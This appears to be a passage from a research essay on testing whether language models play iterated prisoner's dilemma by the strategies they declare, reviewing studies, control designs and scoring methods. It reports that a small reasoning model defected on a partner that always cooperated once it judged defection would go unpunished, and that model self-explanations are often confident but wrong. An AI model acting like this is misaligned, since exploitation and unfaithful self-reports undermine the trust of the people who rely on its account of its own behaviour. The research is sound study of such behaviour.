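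The records (C,D), (C,C) and (C,D), (D,C) differ only in the model's own move in the later round. The partner plays D and then C in both. TFT, GRIM, TF2T and the two triggers respond only to the partner, so each prescribes the same move after both records. Llama gave the same answer to both, but Claude went from 0 to 50, Gemini from 47 to 3, GPT-4o from 43 to 0, and GPT-5 from 50 to 25. The moves an experimenter fills in for the model can therefore decide the result.

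Claude's answers fit a player that retaliates once for each defection. It defects if it has not yet retaliated and cooperates if it has. GPT-4o's answers undermine its GRIM label. A GRIM player defects forever after a single betrayal, so it should defect after (C,D), (C,C), but GPT-4o cooperated there 43 times. The one-round version of GRIM, which looks only at the last round, does prescribe cooperation after that history. The two versions differ only if the player has deviated from the strategy, and the researchers built such a deviation into this history by having the player cooperate after the betrayal.

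Longer records can also contradict a rule inferred from shorter ones. GPT-4o's one-round answers predict its usual move in all sixteen longer records, but Claude's predict it in only eleven. For example, the Forgiver strategy cooperates after any mutual defection, but Claude never cooperated after (C,D), (D,D).

The rule that best fits Llama's choices is to defect only when the partner has exploited its cooperation in both of the last two rounds. This rule matches Llama's usual answer in 19 of the 21 situations, but ALLC matches 18, since the two rules prescribe different moves only after (C,D), (C,D). TF2T matches only 16, because it also punishes defections in rounds where Llama defected too. The best-fitting rule fails in two situations, one of which is a betrayal in round one. Llama cooperated 3 times after that betrayal, but 38 times when a round of mutual cooperation came first.

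A two-round record cannot properly test the two-in-total trigger, because it would show only the last two moves of D C D. The partner's visible moves determine what the trigger prescribes in only four of the sixteen longer-game situations, those where the partner defected twice. In the other twelve, the prescribed move depends on how often the partner defected earlier, which the prompt leaves out.

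### How one sentence changes the rule

The original prompt said the interaction would last several rounds. When Pal and colleagues replaced that line with a statement that the game ends after each round with some probability, GPT-4o began to cooperate after mutual defection, which moved it from GRIM towards WSLS. The size of the shift is unclear because the supplement gives two different sets of numbers for the same experiment.

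| Stated probability of ending | Counts, converted to percentages | Table of inferred rules |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 56% |

Both sets show a rise from zero, and neither follows the probability in any orderly way.

Llama changed in the opposite direction. When told the game would last "several rounds", it cooperated 13, 49 and 28 times after (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D) respectively. When told instead that the game had a 0.01 probability of ending, it never cooperated after any of the three. Its strategy changed from a generous one to GRIM, although the two descriptions of the game's length are hardly different.

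Claude played Forgiver at every stopping probability and when the researchers varied the payoffs within the range that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But its play, too, changed with the wording of the prompt. With "Play like a pro" in the prompt, it cooperated after (D,C) 5 times instead of 50. With "Maximize your own number of points", it defected in every situation, even though the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points.

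A declaration therefore holds only for the prompt in which it was tested. If a model declares its rule under one description of the game and receives the test histories under another, a mismatch between the rule and its moves may show only that the description matters. An experimenter who repeats the test under a second description should also ask for the declaration again.

### Partners that defect on schedule

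A scripted partner can defect during play, instead of the defection being written into a supplied history. In an early example from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection.

This script distinguishes between many of the usual rules. TFT would have returned to cooperation in round three and T2 in round four, while ALLC, TF2T and the two triggers would never have defected. GPT-4's moves fit GRIM, and the paper calls the model unforgiving. But they fit WSLS equally well, since WSLS keeps defecting as long as its partner cooperates. A second defection by the partner would have distinguished the two, because WSLS returns to cooperation after mutual defection.

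GPT-4 may also have been taking advantage of a harmless partner. When the researchers told it beforehand that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. Punishment and exploitation can both lead to continued defection after a single betrayal, so we can't tell them apart from the moves alone.

GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It then resumed cooperation in round three, when TFT would have. As with the stopping probability, a sentence about the game changed which rule GPT-4's moves fitted. Changing the names or order of the options, or paying in dollars or coins instead of points, did not make it more forgiving.

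Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had the partner switch rules mid-game. A switch from cooperation to defection takes the game off the cooperative path after many friendly rounds, which is where a declared response to betrayal needs testing. The informative moves come immediately after the switch. TFT and GRIM defect one round after the partner's first defection, while TF2T and the two triggers wait for a second defection. From then on, all five defect in every round, as they would against the partner that always defects in Monoli and colleagues' experiment.

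The paper reports average rates of cooperation, which do not show those first moves. Cooperation fell by about 20 per cent at the switch and then slowly recovered. None of the five rules would produce a recovery if the partner kept defecting, but an average over many games cannot show whether any single game followed one of them. The researchers also switched partners from defection to cooperation, after which TFT returns to cooperation and GRIM keeps defecting, but they plotted that result as an average too. In their table comparing the models with ten people, the models adjusted faster, in 3.7 rounds against 5.4, but the researchers write in their list of contributions that models adapt worse than humans.

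A model can also defect against a partner that has never defected. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in thirty-round games against five fixed opponents. In one game against ALLC, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. TFT, GRIM and every other rule that defects only in response to a defection would have cooperated throughout.

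The researchers looked for the cause in the text the model generated before each move. After every sentence, they measured the probability the model gave to each type of opponent and to defecting. In round 14 of a game against ALLC, the model first settled on the correct type of opponent, and the probability of defection rose sharply within about five sentences. The same happened more generally in the later rounds of games against ALLC. The model's policy seems to have been to cooperate until it was confident that defection would go unpunished.

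A test made up only of betrayals would miss a model that forgives one defection and punishes two, as it declared, but exploits a partner who has cooperated for long enough. The test histories should therefore include some long runs of unbroken cooperation. TFT and GRIM both cooperate after such a run, so it cannot distinguish between them, but a defection there would be inconsistent with both.

### Responses averaged over many opponents

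Games against many fixed opponents produce plenty of defections, but averaging a model's replies can hide which rule it follows. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, with 13 fixed strategies as opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. These games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the full history and the number of rounds. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected, pooled over opponents and over several cooperation games.

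| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

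Affonso compares the strict reciprocators to TFT and the grudge-holders to GRIM because the grudge-holders cooperate less often after a defection. But TFT and GRIM both prescribe defection after a defection, so the difference between cooperation rates of 4.5 and 0.3 per cent does not distinguish the two strategies. The classification is also inconsistent, because GPT-4.1 cooperates less often after a defection than Gemini 3 Pro but is classed as the reciprocator.

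TFT and GRIM differ in how often they cooperate after the partner has cooperated. If the partner defects only in round four of a ten-round game, eight rounds follow a cooperative move by the partner. TFT cooperates in all eight, while GRIM cooperates in three because it keeps defecting in rounds six to ten. Both defect in round five, immediately after the partner's defection.

Gemini 3 Flash's 83.6 per cent could therefore reflect some continued punishment of earlier defections, but it could also have other causes. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, never cooperated in round ten, so its rate could not have exceeded eight rounds in nine even with a partner that always cooperated. A better measure of lasting punishment would be how often a model cooperates when its partner has just cooperated but defected earlier, excluding the last round. Anyone could compute this from the round-by-round data Affonso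 has published.

In Pal and colleagues' one-round prompts, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 99 of 100 replies after its partner had cooperated. In this study, the same model did so 14.3 per cent of the time. The two studies differ in their games, the sampling temperature, the amount of history shown and whether the model knew which round was last. Nobody has established which of these differences accounts for the gap.

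The mix of opponents can change such averages even when the prompt is fixed. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in seven tournaments, most of them against ten well-known strategies. In a tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 15.5 per cent of the rounds after a partner had exploited it. In another with the same stopping probability, where it faced mainly other language models, it did so in 47.3 per cent. A rule based only on the previous round would give about the same rate in both. GPT-4o mini's choices evidently depended on more of the history, which differed between the two groups of opponents.

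### Rules named beside the moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros also had the models write a short rationale before every move, nearly 32,000 in all. In some of these, the models named a rule. In a tournament where each game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash once opened with cooperation and described its approach as tit-for-tat, saying it would then mirror the opponent.

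That text is close to a declaration, but the rest of the tournament gives reason to doubt it. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of its moves there, and never after a round of mutual cooperation, when TFT would have cooperated. The paper doesn't report whether the game with the tit-for-tat rationale went beyond its first round. Most games in that tournament did not, so the rule Gemini named may never have been tested.

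The rationale also gave the expected length of the game as four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. The researchers argue that this error explains the unusual cooperation, and that the written reasoning therefore shapes the move. If they are right, the rationale described a plan based on a miscalculation about that particular game, and it would be a poor guide to what Gemini does when it calculates the length correctly.

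Another of Gemini's rationales shows how difficult it is to infer rules from cooperative play. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, Gemini concluded that its opponent was playing either ALLC or a reciprocal strategy like TFT. The opponent was playing WSLS, which was also consistent with those six rounds.

Asking a model for its reasons may affect how it responds to defection. In a sample of the rationales, OpenAI's models retaliated after 76.2 per cent of defections when they had discussed the opponent's likely behaviour, and never when they had not. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6 and 84.9 per cent. The discussion may not have caused the retaliation, since the history of play could have prompted both. Still, a test that asks for a rationale with each move should do so in every condition, and its results may not apply to prompts that forbid explanations, as Pal and colleagues' did.

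### What nobody has yet tried

None of these six studies asked a model to declare the rule it would follow for the whole game. Pal and colleagues, Akata and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues asked for moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected the reasoning behind individual moves, as did Affonso. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces* asked the model to name its opponent's rule.

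Other researchers have carried out the missing parts separately. Anwar and Georgalos recorded the rules that GPT-5.2 stated in chat, but the histories came from its play with human partners. Willis and colleagues obtained complete strategies from models and turned them into programs, which played in the models' place. Suzuki and Arita (2024), whose experiment Pal and colleagues describe, queried Llama 2 fifty times on every possible two-round history. They first gave the model a sentence describing its character, such as one about pursuing personal gain, so the experiment tested how it acted on an assigned description.

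A literature search in December 2026 found no study that establishes what a model's declared strategy means and then gives the same model histories chosen to distinguish that strategy from alternatives. A basic test of a declared strategy that triggers after two defections in total needs only two histories, D and D C D. Collecting fifty replies to each would take 100 queries, compared with the roughly 40,000 that Pal and colleagues made.

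## Scoring the answers

The simplest score for a test is the share of the model's moves that match its declared rule, but a model can score highly without following the rule. Suppose a model has declared TF2T and plays 20 rounds against a partner that defects only in rounds five and six. TF2T prescribes only one defection, in round seven, so a model that always cooperates matches it in 19 of the 20 rounds, or 95 per cent. A model that plays TFT, which retaliates after every defection, also scores 95 per cent, because its only mismatch is a defection in round six.

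### Counting the answers that separate two rules

A better score compares the declared rule with one rival at a time and counts only answers in rounds where the two prescribe different moves. In this game, TF2T and ALLC differ only in round seven, where the model that always cooperates scores 0 out of 1. TF2T and TFT differ only in round six, where the TFT player scores 0 out of 1.

The experimenter should also report cooperative and punishing answers separately. For example, a test of the two-in-total trigger might collect fifty replies after D, where the rule prescribes cooperation, and fifty after D C D, where it prescribes defection.

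| Rule the model follows | Cooperated after D | Defected after D C D | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-in-total trigger | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| ALLC | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| TFT | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Random choice | about 25 of 50 | about 25 of 50 | about 50% |

The last three models have the same overall score, although they behave very differently. The overall score also depends on how many replies the experimenter collects for each history. With ninety replies after D and ten after D C D, ALLC would score 90 per cent.

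### How strongly an answer favours a rule

A likelihood ratio measures how much an answer favours one rule over another. A model that follows the declared rule makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the slip rate. If a rival rule prescribes the opposite move, a model that follows the rival makes the declared rule's move only when it slips, with probability γ. With a slip rate of 5 per cent, an answer that matches the declared rule therefore favours it by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. When both rules prescribe the same move, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the answer favours neither rule.

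If *a* of the separating answers match the declared rule, *b* match the rival, and slips are independent, the combined ratio is

((1 − γ) / γ)^(a − b)

On the D C D D C script described earlier, TFT and GRIM differ in two rounds, so if a model makes every TFT move, its answers favour TFT over GRIM by 19², or 361, to 1. TF2T and the two-in-a-row trigger differ only in round six, so the script can favour one over the other by at most 19 to 1. The next table shows how strongly a perfect run of TF2T moves would favour TF2T over each rival.

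| Rival | Rounds that separate it from TF2T | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| Two-in-a-row trigger | 6 | 19 to 1 |
| TFT | 2 and 4 | 361 to 1 |
| Two-in-total trigger | 4 and 6 | 361 to 1 |
| GRIM | 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 130,321 to 1 |

A single slip can reverse a ratio based on one answer, from 19 to 1 in favour of TF2T to 19 to 1 against it. If the model plays the script three times, three answers that match TF2T give 6,859 to 1 in its favour, and two matches with one slip still give 19 to 1.

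The experimenter also has to combine the ratio with how plausible each rule was beforehand. An experimenter who thought ALLC ten times as likely as TF2T should think TF2T only about twice as likely as ALLC after one answer that fits TF2T but not ALLC. A large ratio also shows only that one rule fits better than another. The answers of a model that follows neither TFT nor GRIM can still favour TFT by 361 to 1, so the experimenter should also report any answers that don't match the better-fitting rule.

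### Repeated replies to one history

If all *n* replies to the same history match the declared rule and the replies are independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the model's rate of departure is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 50 replies sampled for a history match the declared strategy, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the model's rate of mismatches is about 6 per cent. The limit is about 26 per cent for 10 matching replies and 1 per cent for 300. These limits apply only to the history, prompt and sampling settings tested. They do not apply at temperature zero, where the replies are not independent.

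Sampling more replies to one history does not replace testing more histories. A model that cooperates fifty times after D might be following ALLC, TF2T or either trigger, and the likelihood ratio between any two of these strategies would still be 1 after 5,000 replies. Claude's answers in Pal and colleagues' two-round test also showed that replies to one history don't reveal how a model answers a similar one. Small edits can have large effects outside games too. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's two parameters.

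Different wordings of the same question cause a similar problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a one-shot game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. Each situation had twelve versions, which varied the letters for the options and their order. In one situation, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Each option came first in half the versions, so the model chose each exactly 50 per cent of the time, which looks random even though the order of the options determined every reply.

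Foster therefore treats replies to the same version as related when calculating the uncertainty. If *n* replies come in groups of *m*, and replies within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent replies. With forty replies to each of twelve versions and a correlation of 0.5, 480 replies are worth about 23. If every version always gets the same answer, they are worth 12.

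### Rules with chance in them

No single reply can contradict a declaration such as "I retaliate, but forgive one defection in ten", so the experimenter has to compare the observed rate of forgiveness with the declared one. Suppose first that the model never makes mistakes in carrying out its strategy. One cooperative reply to a defection then rules out a strategy that never forgives. If the model forgives 10 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no forgiveness in *n* replies to defections is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 29 replies.

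Slips make it much harder to distinguish a rule that never forgives from one that forgives 10 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent slip rate, a model following the first rule still cooperates in 5 per cent of replies. A model following the second cooperates in 14 per cent, because slips also turn some of its intended defections into cooperation. Telling the two rules apart takes about 110 replies. If the experimenter chooses the forgiving rule when at least ten of them are cooperative, the chance of a wrong decision is below 5 per cent whichever rule the model follows.

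If there are no slips, telling a 10 per cent cooperation rate from a 30 per cent rate takes 41 replies, with eight cooperative replies as the dividing line. The likelihood ratio can also be used to compare the two rates. Each cooperative reply favours 30 per cent over 10 per cent by 3 to 1, and each defection favours 10 per cent by 9 to 7, so 15 cooperative replies out of 50 favour 30 per cent by about 2,200 to 1.

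In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to score a model's reports about itself. They trained a model to produce flips of named coins with different biases, asked it for each coin's probability of heads, and scored each answer by how probable the model's own flips would be if that answer were correct. They then trained the model to make its reports fit its flips. For coins held out from this later training, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

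A model may also be unable to follow a rule that involves chance. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. The models almost always gave whichever answer was more likely, so when asked to answer "1" 49 per cent of the time, they answered "0" nearly every time. In another task, five models correctly worked out that they should choose one option 40 per cent of the time, then almost never chose it. A model that behaved this way would fail to carry out a plan to forgive 10 per cent of defections.

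Foster found the same weakness in six newer models. None could reliably follow stated probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent without help, and showing them their earlier choices did not solve the problem. Giving them a tool that returned random numbers improved their results sharply. An experimenter could therefore include a random number between 0 and 1 in each test history. If the model has declared that it forgives when the number is below 0.1, its strategy prescribes a definite move for every history, and the experimenter can score the replies like any others. The results would describe how the model plays when given random numbers, and the model might play differently without them.

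### How a slip rate can hide a wrong rule

All these calculations depend on the slip rate. If the experimenter estimates it from the same answers that test the rule, real departures from the rule can be counted as slips. The model that always cooperated in the 20-round game departed from TF2T in the only round where the rule prescribed punishment, yet the best-fitting slip rate is 1/20, or 5 per cent, which looks like an ordinary level of error.

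Where the departures occur can help show whether they are random slips. Suppose a model departs from its rule in 10 of 200 replies, with 50 replies to each of four histories. Two or three departures on each history would be consistent with a 5 per cent slip rate. If all ten came on one history, the departure rate there would be 20 per cent, and random slips at 5 per cent would produce ten or more on that history only about once in 6,300 tests.

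Romero and Rosokha found this effect among the 124 people in their main experiment, most of whose written strategies involved chance. When they fitted only deterministic rules to the moves, they estimated that 41 per cent of people played TFT and 21 per cent GRIM. When they added rules that involved chance, these shares fell to 20 and 18 per cent, and they estimated that another 20 per cent played a version of TFT that forgives about 29 per cent of betrayals. The first analysis had counted much of this deliberate forgiveness as error. The second fitted far better, with a log-likelihood of −6,965 compared with −9,044.

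Adding rules with chance is also risky, because they are flexible enough to fit players who do not use them. Semi-Grim, for example, cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and otherwise cooperates with a fixed probability. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55 per cent of players in one earlier experiment used TFT, while the economist Yves Breitmoser estimated from the same data that 90 per cent used Semi-Grim. When Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's list to their own data, Semi-Grim ranked among the most popular rules, although nobody had specified it. The dispute continues, and *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2024) reanalysed 12 experiments and again found strong evidence that players randomise.

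Tests of language models can largely avoid this dispute, because the experimenter can repeat exactly the same history and see whether the answers vary. The experimenter can also estimate the slip rate from separate data, by instructing other copies of the model to follow the declared rule and counting their mistakes on each test history. A separate rate for each history is safer than one rate for all. Slip rates may also differ between rules. Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, compared 60 versions of SFEM and selected one in which slip rates vary by strategy.

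Whatever the source, the experimenter should report the result for several slip rates. The ratio of 361 to 1 in favour of TFT falls to 81 to 1 at a slip rate of 10 per cent, and to 16 to 1 at 20 per cent.

### Whether the declaration improves predictions

A declaration can match a model's moves and still tell an observer nothing new. A second measure is how much it improves predictions of the model's play beyond what the earlier moves allow. One observer, which may be another language model, sees the game and the earlier moves and predicts the model's reply to each test history. A second observer sees the declaration as well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this method to models' explanations of their answers. They divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

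(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A result of 1 means that the explanation corrected every wrong prediction, and a negative result means that it made predictions worse.

For example, suppose a model has cooperated in every earlier round and declares the two-in-total trigger. An observer who has not seen the declaration guesses that the model plays TFT, while one who has seen the declaration predicts the trigger's moves. The test histories are D, DD, DCD and DDC.

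| Rule the model follows | Accuracy without the declaration | Accuracy with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-in-total trigger | 50% | 100% | +50 |
| GRIM | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| ALLC | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| TFT | 100% | 50% | −50 |

A false declaration can therefore have a gain of zero, as it does for GRIM and ALLC, so this measure can supplement the separating-answer scores but not replace them. The gain also depends on the first observer's guess. If that observer had guessed GRIM, the same false declaration would have lowered accuracy for a GRIM player from 100 to 75 per cent.

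Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two patients with slightly different records had heart disease. Five other models tried to predict a model's second answer using its explanation of the first. The explanations improved predictions for every model, by between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible gain, but 5 to 15 per cent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The average gain was smallest, at 6 per cent, on moral dilemmas. In one, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, which killed four men instead of four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. But it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

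Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit. They studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and had five models predict whether an edit to the prompt would change it. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained these two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because their tasks do. A game history, with a few moves and two possible answers, looks more like a patient record than an open-ended conversation. That gives some reason to expect explanations to help, but neither study used repeated games.

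The result also depends on the observer and the kind of explanation. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger observer's by about 15, since the stronger one predicted better without them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same researchers found gains of 18 to 24 points from step-by-step reasoning, but only 3 to 4 from short explanations written after the answer. A one-sentence declaration is closer to the short explanations. Llama's step-by-step reasoning also helped predict other models' answers, so some of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning.

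A useful control is to substitute a declaration by a different model that made the same earlier moves. If the substitute helps just as much, the improvement may come from general information about how models play. In a similar comparison by Mayne and colleagues, models' own explanations provided 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the possible gain than other models' explanations did.

An observer may also ignore the declaration and rely on what it already knows. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that models could often predict a text classifier's output by classifying the text themselves. They recommend including more cases where the classifier is wrong, since these reveal what is peculiar to it. The equivalent in a game is to use more histories on which the declared rule differs from common rules such as TFT. *A Removal Based Approach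 to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the observer to predict the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. This instruction is sensible but may not be enough, because a similar one generally lowered accuracy in Poché and colleagues' experiment.

Hiding what the options mean can create another shortcut. When Poché and colleagues replaced class names with numbers, the best-scoring explanation only revealed which number stood for which class. Likewise, if a game labels its moves L and R, a declaration containing the word "cooperate" may help the observer just by revealing what kind of game it is. The observer without the declaration should therefore also be told which letter means cooperation.

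Accuracy is a poor measure for a rule that involves chance. If a model forgives 30 per cent of defections, an observer who always predicts retaliation is right 70 per cent of the time, and an observer who knows the exact rate can do no better. The experimenter should instead ask each observer for the probability of each possible move, then add up the logarithms of the probabilities given to the moves the model made. An observer who learns the 30 per cent rate from the declaration then scores higher, on average, than one who guessed 10 per cent.

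## Why a model may depart from the rule it declared

Suppose a model declares the two-in-total trigger but cooperates in most of its replies to D C D, where the trigger prescribes defection. A likelihood ratio can show that these replies are too frequent to be slips, but it can't show why the model gave them. The table lists five explanations, each with a control that helps test it.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
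|---|---|---|
| The declaration never described the model's play | Assign the rule as an instruction | The model follows the rule when told to, but not otherwise |
| The model cannot carry out the rule, because it miscounts or loses track | Have it apply the rule for a third party, and state the number of defections outright | It gets the third party's move wrong, or gets its own move right once it has the count |
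| The experimenter misread the rule | Have the model write the rule as a program, and let the program choose the move | The program makes the same move as the model |
| The model changed its mind, or never meant the declaration | Ask for the declaration again after the test history | The model declares a different rule |
| The model did not accept the history as real | Ask it afterwards what it thinks happened | It reports doubts more often than after genuine games |

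Most of these results fit more than one explanation. For example, a model that had revised its strategy would also follow the declared rule when instructed to. The experimenter therefore needs several controls, each run in fresh copies of the conversation so that one answer cannot influence another.

### Running the controls

For the third-party control, the experimenter tells the model that another player follows the declared rule, shows it the same history and asks for that player's next move. A prompt in *Observer, Not Player* (2025) is easy to adapt for this. There, the model observes a rock-paper-scissors game and picks from a list the rule each player is following, while in the control it is given the rule and picks the move. The control works best in two versions, one that states the rule in the model's own sentence and one that uses the experimenter's exact version of it. If the model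 applies the exact version correctly but chooses a different move when given its own sentence, the experimenter has probably misread the sentence.

An experimenter who assigns the rule as an instruction should keep the game the same, because a model may be able to follow a rule in one game but not in another. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) prompted a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to play rules like TFT. The model did so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but similar prompts did not produce robust cooperation in two games about dividing items.

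The experimenter can state the count by adding a line such as "Your partner has defected in two rounds so far". If the model then defects after D C D, it may have lost count without the line. But the line also draws attention to the defections, which could make any model more likely to retaliate. The experimenter can check for this by adding "Your partner has defected in one round so far" to the history D, where the trigger prescribes cooperation. If defection rises there too, the line is encouraging retaliation.

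The model should write a program that implements its rule immediately after declaring it. Miscounting, a change of mind or doubt about the record can affect the model's moves, but not the output of a correct program. If the program defects after D C D, as the experimenter expected, but the model cooperates, then the experimenter read the declaration the same way the model did when it wrote the program, so a difference in interpretation does not explain the departure.

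Asking the model after its move what happened is the weakest control, because the model may invent an account that fits the move. Reasoning written before the move is somewhat better evidence. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats such reasoning as a record of what the model represented as relevant just before it chose, rather than as certain evidence of hidden mental states. The questions should cover how often the partner defected, in which rounds, and whether the model believed the history it was shown, since models sometimes recognise text inserted by someone else.

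### Whether models can follow a rule they know

Some models make many mistakes even with simple rules. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave models records of rock-paper-scissors games and a list of rules the players might be following, such as copying the opponent's last move. The models had to work out the rule and predict the next move, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. In one test the researchers supplied the true record at every step so that mistakes could not accumulate.

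| Model | Correct next moves when the model had identified the player's rule | Correct next moves in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

Even after identifying the rule, GPT-5 got about one move in ten wrong and GPT-5-mini got three in ten. The two DeepSeek entries are the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accessed in two ways. The gap between them suggests that a model that fails a test when it has to answer immediately might pass if it could reason first.

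Rules that depended on the previous two rounds were harder. DeepSeek Reasoner still identified the players well but followed their rules less consistently. In a separate task, models continued letter sequences governed by probabilistic rules. When each letter depended on the previous eight, giving the models the exact rule did not consistently remove their errors.

These results make inability a plausible explanation for a mismatch in a long game, but a less plausible one after a three-round history such as D C D, which leaves little to lose track of. Wang and colleagues' main records ran from 100 to 1,000 rounds. An experimenter who finds a mismatch only in long histories should suspect the model's memory first.

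The position of a defection in the history may also affect whether a model follows its declared rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open-weight models using probes, simple statistical models that read information from a network's internal activity. In round 15 of a repeated game, a probe quickly learned to read the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama 3.1 70B's activity, but needed much more training to read the moves in between. If this affects play, a model that declared a two-in-total trigger might respond to defections in rounds 1 and 14 but miss one in round 7. The experimenter can test this by moving the defections within a history of fixed length.

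A model may also fail to use information it has. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to read an estimate of the opponent's mix of moves from each model's internal activity. The best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. The models also underused the estimates they gave when asked directly. So a model that correctly reports two defections may still have moved as if there had been one.

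The models departed from their declared rules partly because they favoured the option labelled A, wherever it appeared in the list. If defection is labelled B, this preference can look like forgiveness, so the experimenter should swap the labels in half the trials. The gap between what a model reports and how it plays is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but returned with three.

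Researchers call a model's failure to act on its own reasoning the knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in small Gemma2 models choosing among buttons with unknown rewards. The models' reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but in 64 per cent of those cases they chose the best button they had already tried instead of acting on that reasoning.

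### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked separately whether a model's decisions in poker followed from its reasoning and whether its actions matched its decisions. When the models stated their decision on a labelled line, the action differed in 0.3 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and none for DeepSeek-v4-pro. When a program extracted the decision from free text instead, the apparent mismatch was 22 to 33 per cent, because the reasoning mentioned several possible actions in passing. A test of a declared rule could produce the same false mismatches if it extracted the model's intended move from prose.

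A model can misapply its declared rule before it chooses an action. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its estimated chance of winning, the cost of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule for comparing the two, and its decision. The rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the cost share by more than 0.05. In one hand the chance was 0.42 and the cost share was 0.25, so the threshold for raising was 0.30. The model calculated this threshold correctly, but wrote that 0.42 was not significantly above it and called instead of raising.

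Such misapplications made up 65 per cent of the errors that Wang could interpret. Badly wrong estimates accounted for 19 per cent, and the rest were borderline cases. In 97 per cent of the misapplications, the rule called for a raise and the model chose something more passive. Wang argues that arithmetic mistakes would have caused errors in both directions, so a cautious habit was probably overriding the rule. A habit of cooperating could override a declared threat in the same way. The model would then cooperate when its rule prescribed defection but seldom defect when the rule prescribed cooperation. A model that miscounted should sometimes also retaliate too early.

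Wang also concludes that supplying the rule does not help models follow it, because models given a rule in the prompt matched the reference action in only 49 to 55 per cent of decisions. But that prompt told them to "call or raise" with a favourable hand, while the reference action was often specifically to raise. In those cases, a model that called had followed its instructions but was scored as wrong. An experimenter who assigns a declared rule as an instruction should score the model against exactly that rule.

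### Announcements that models break

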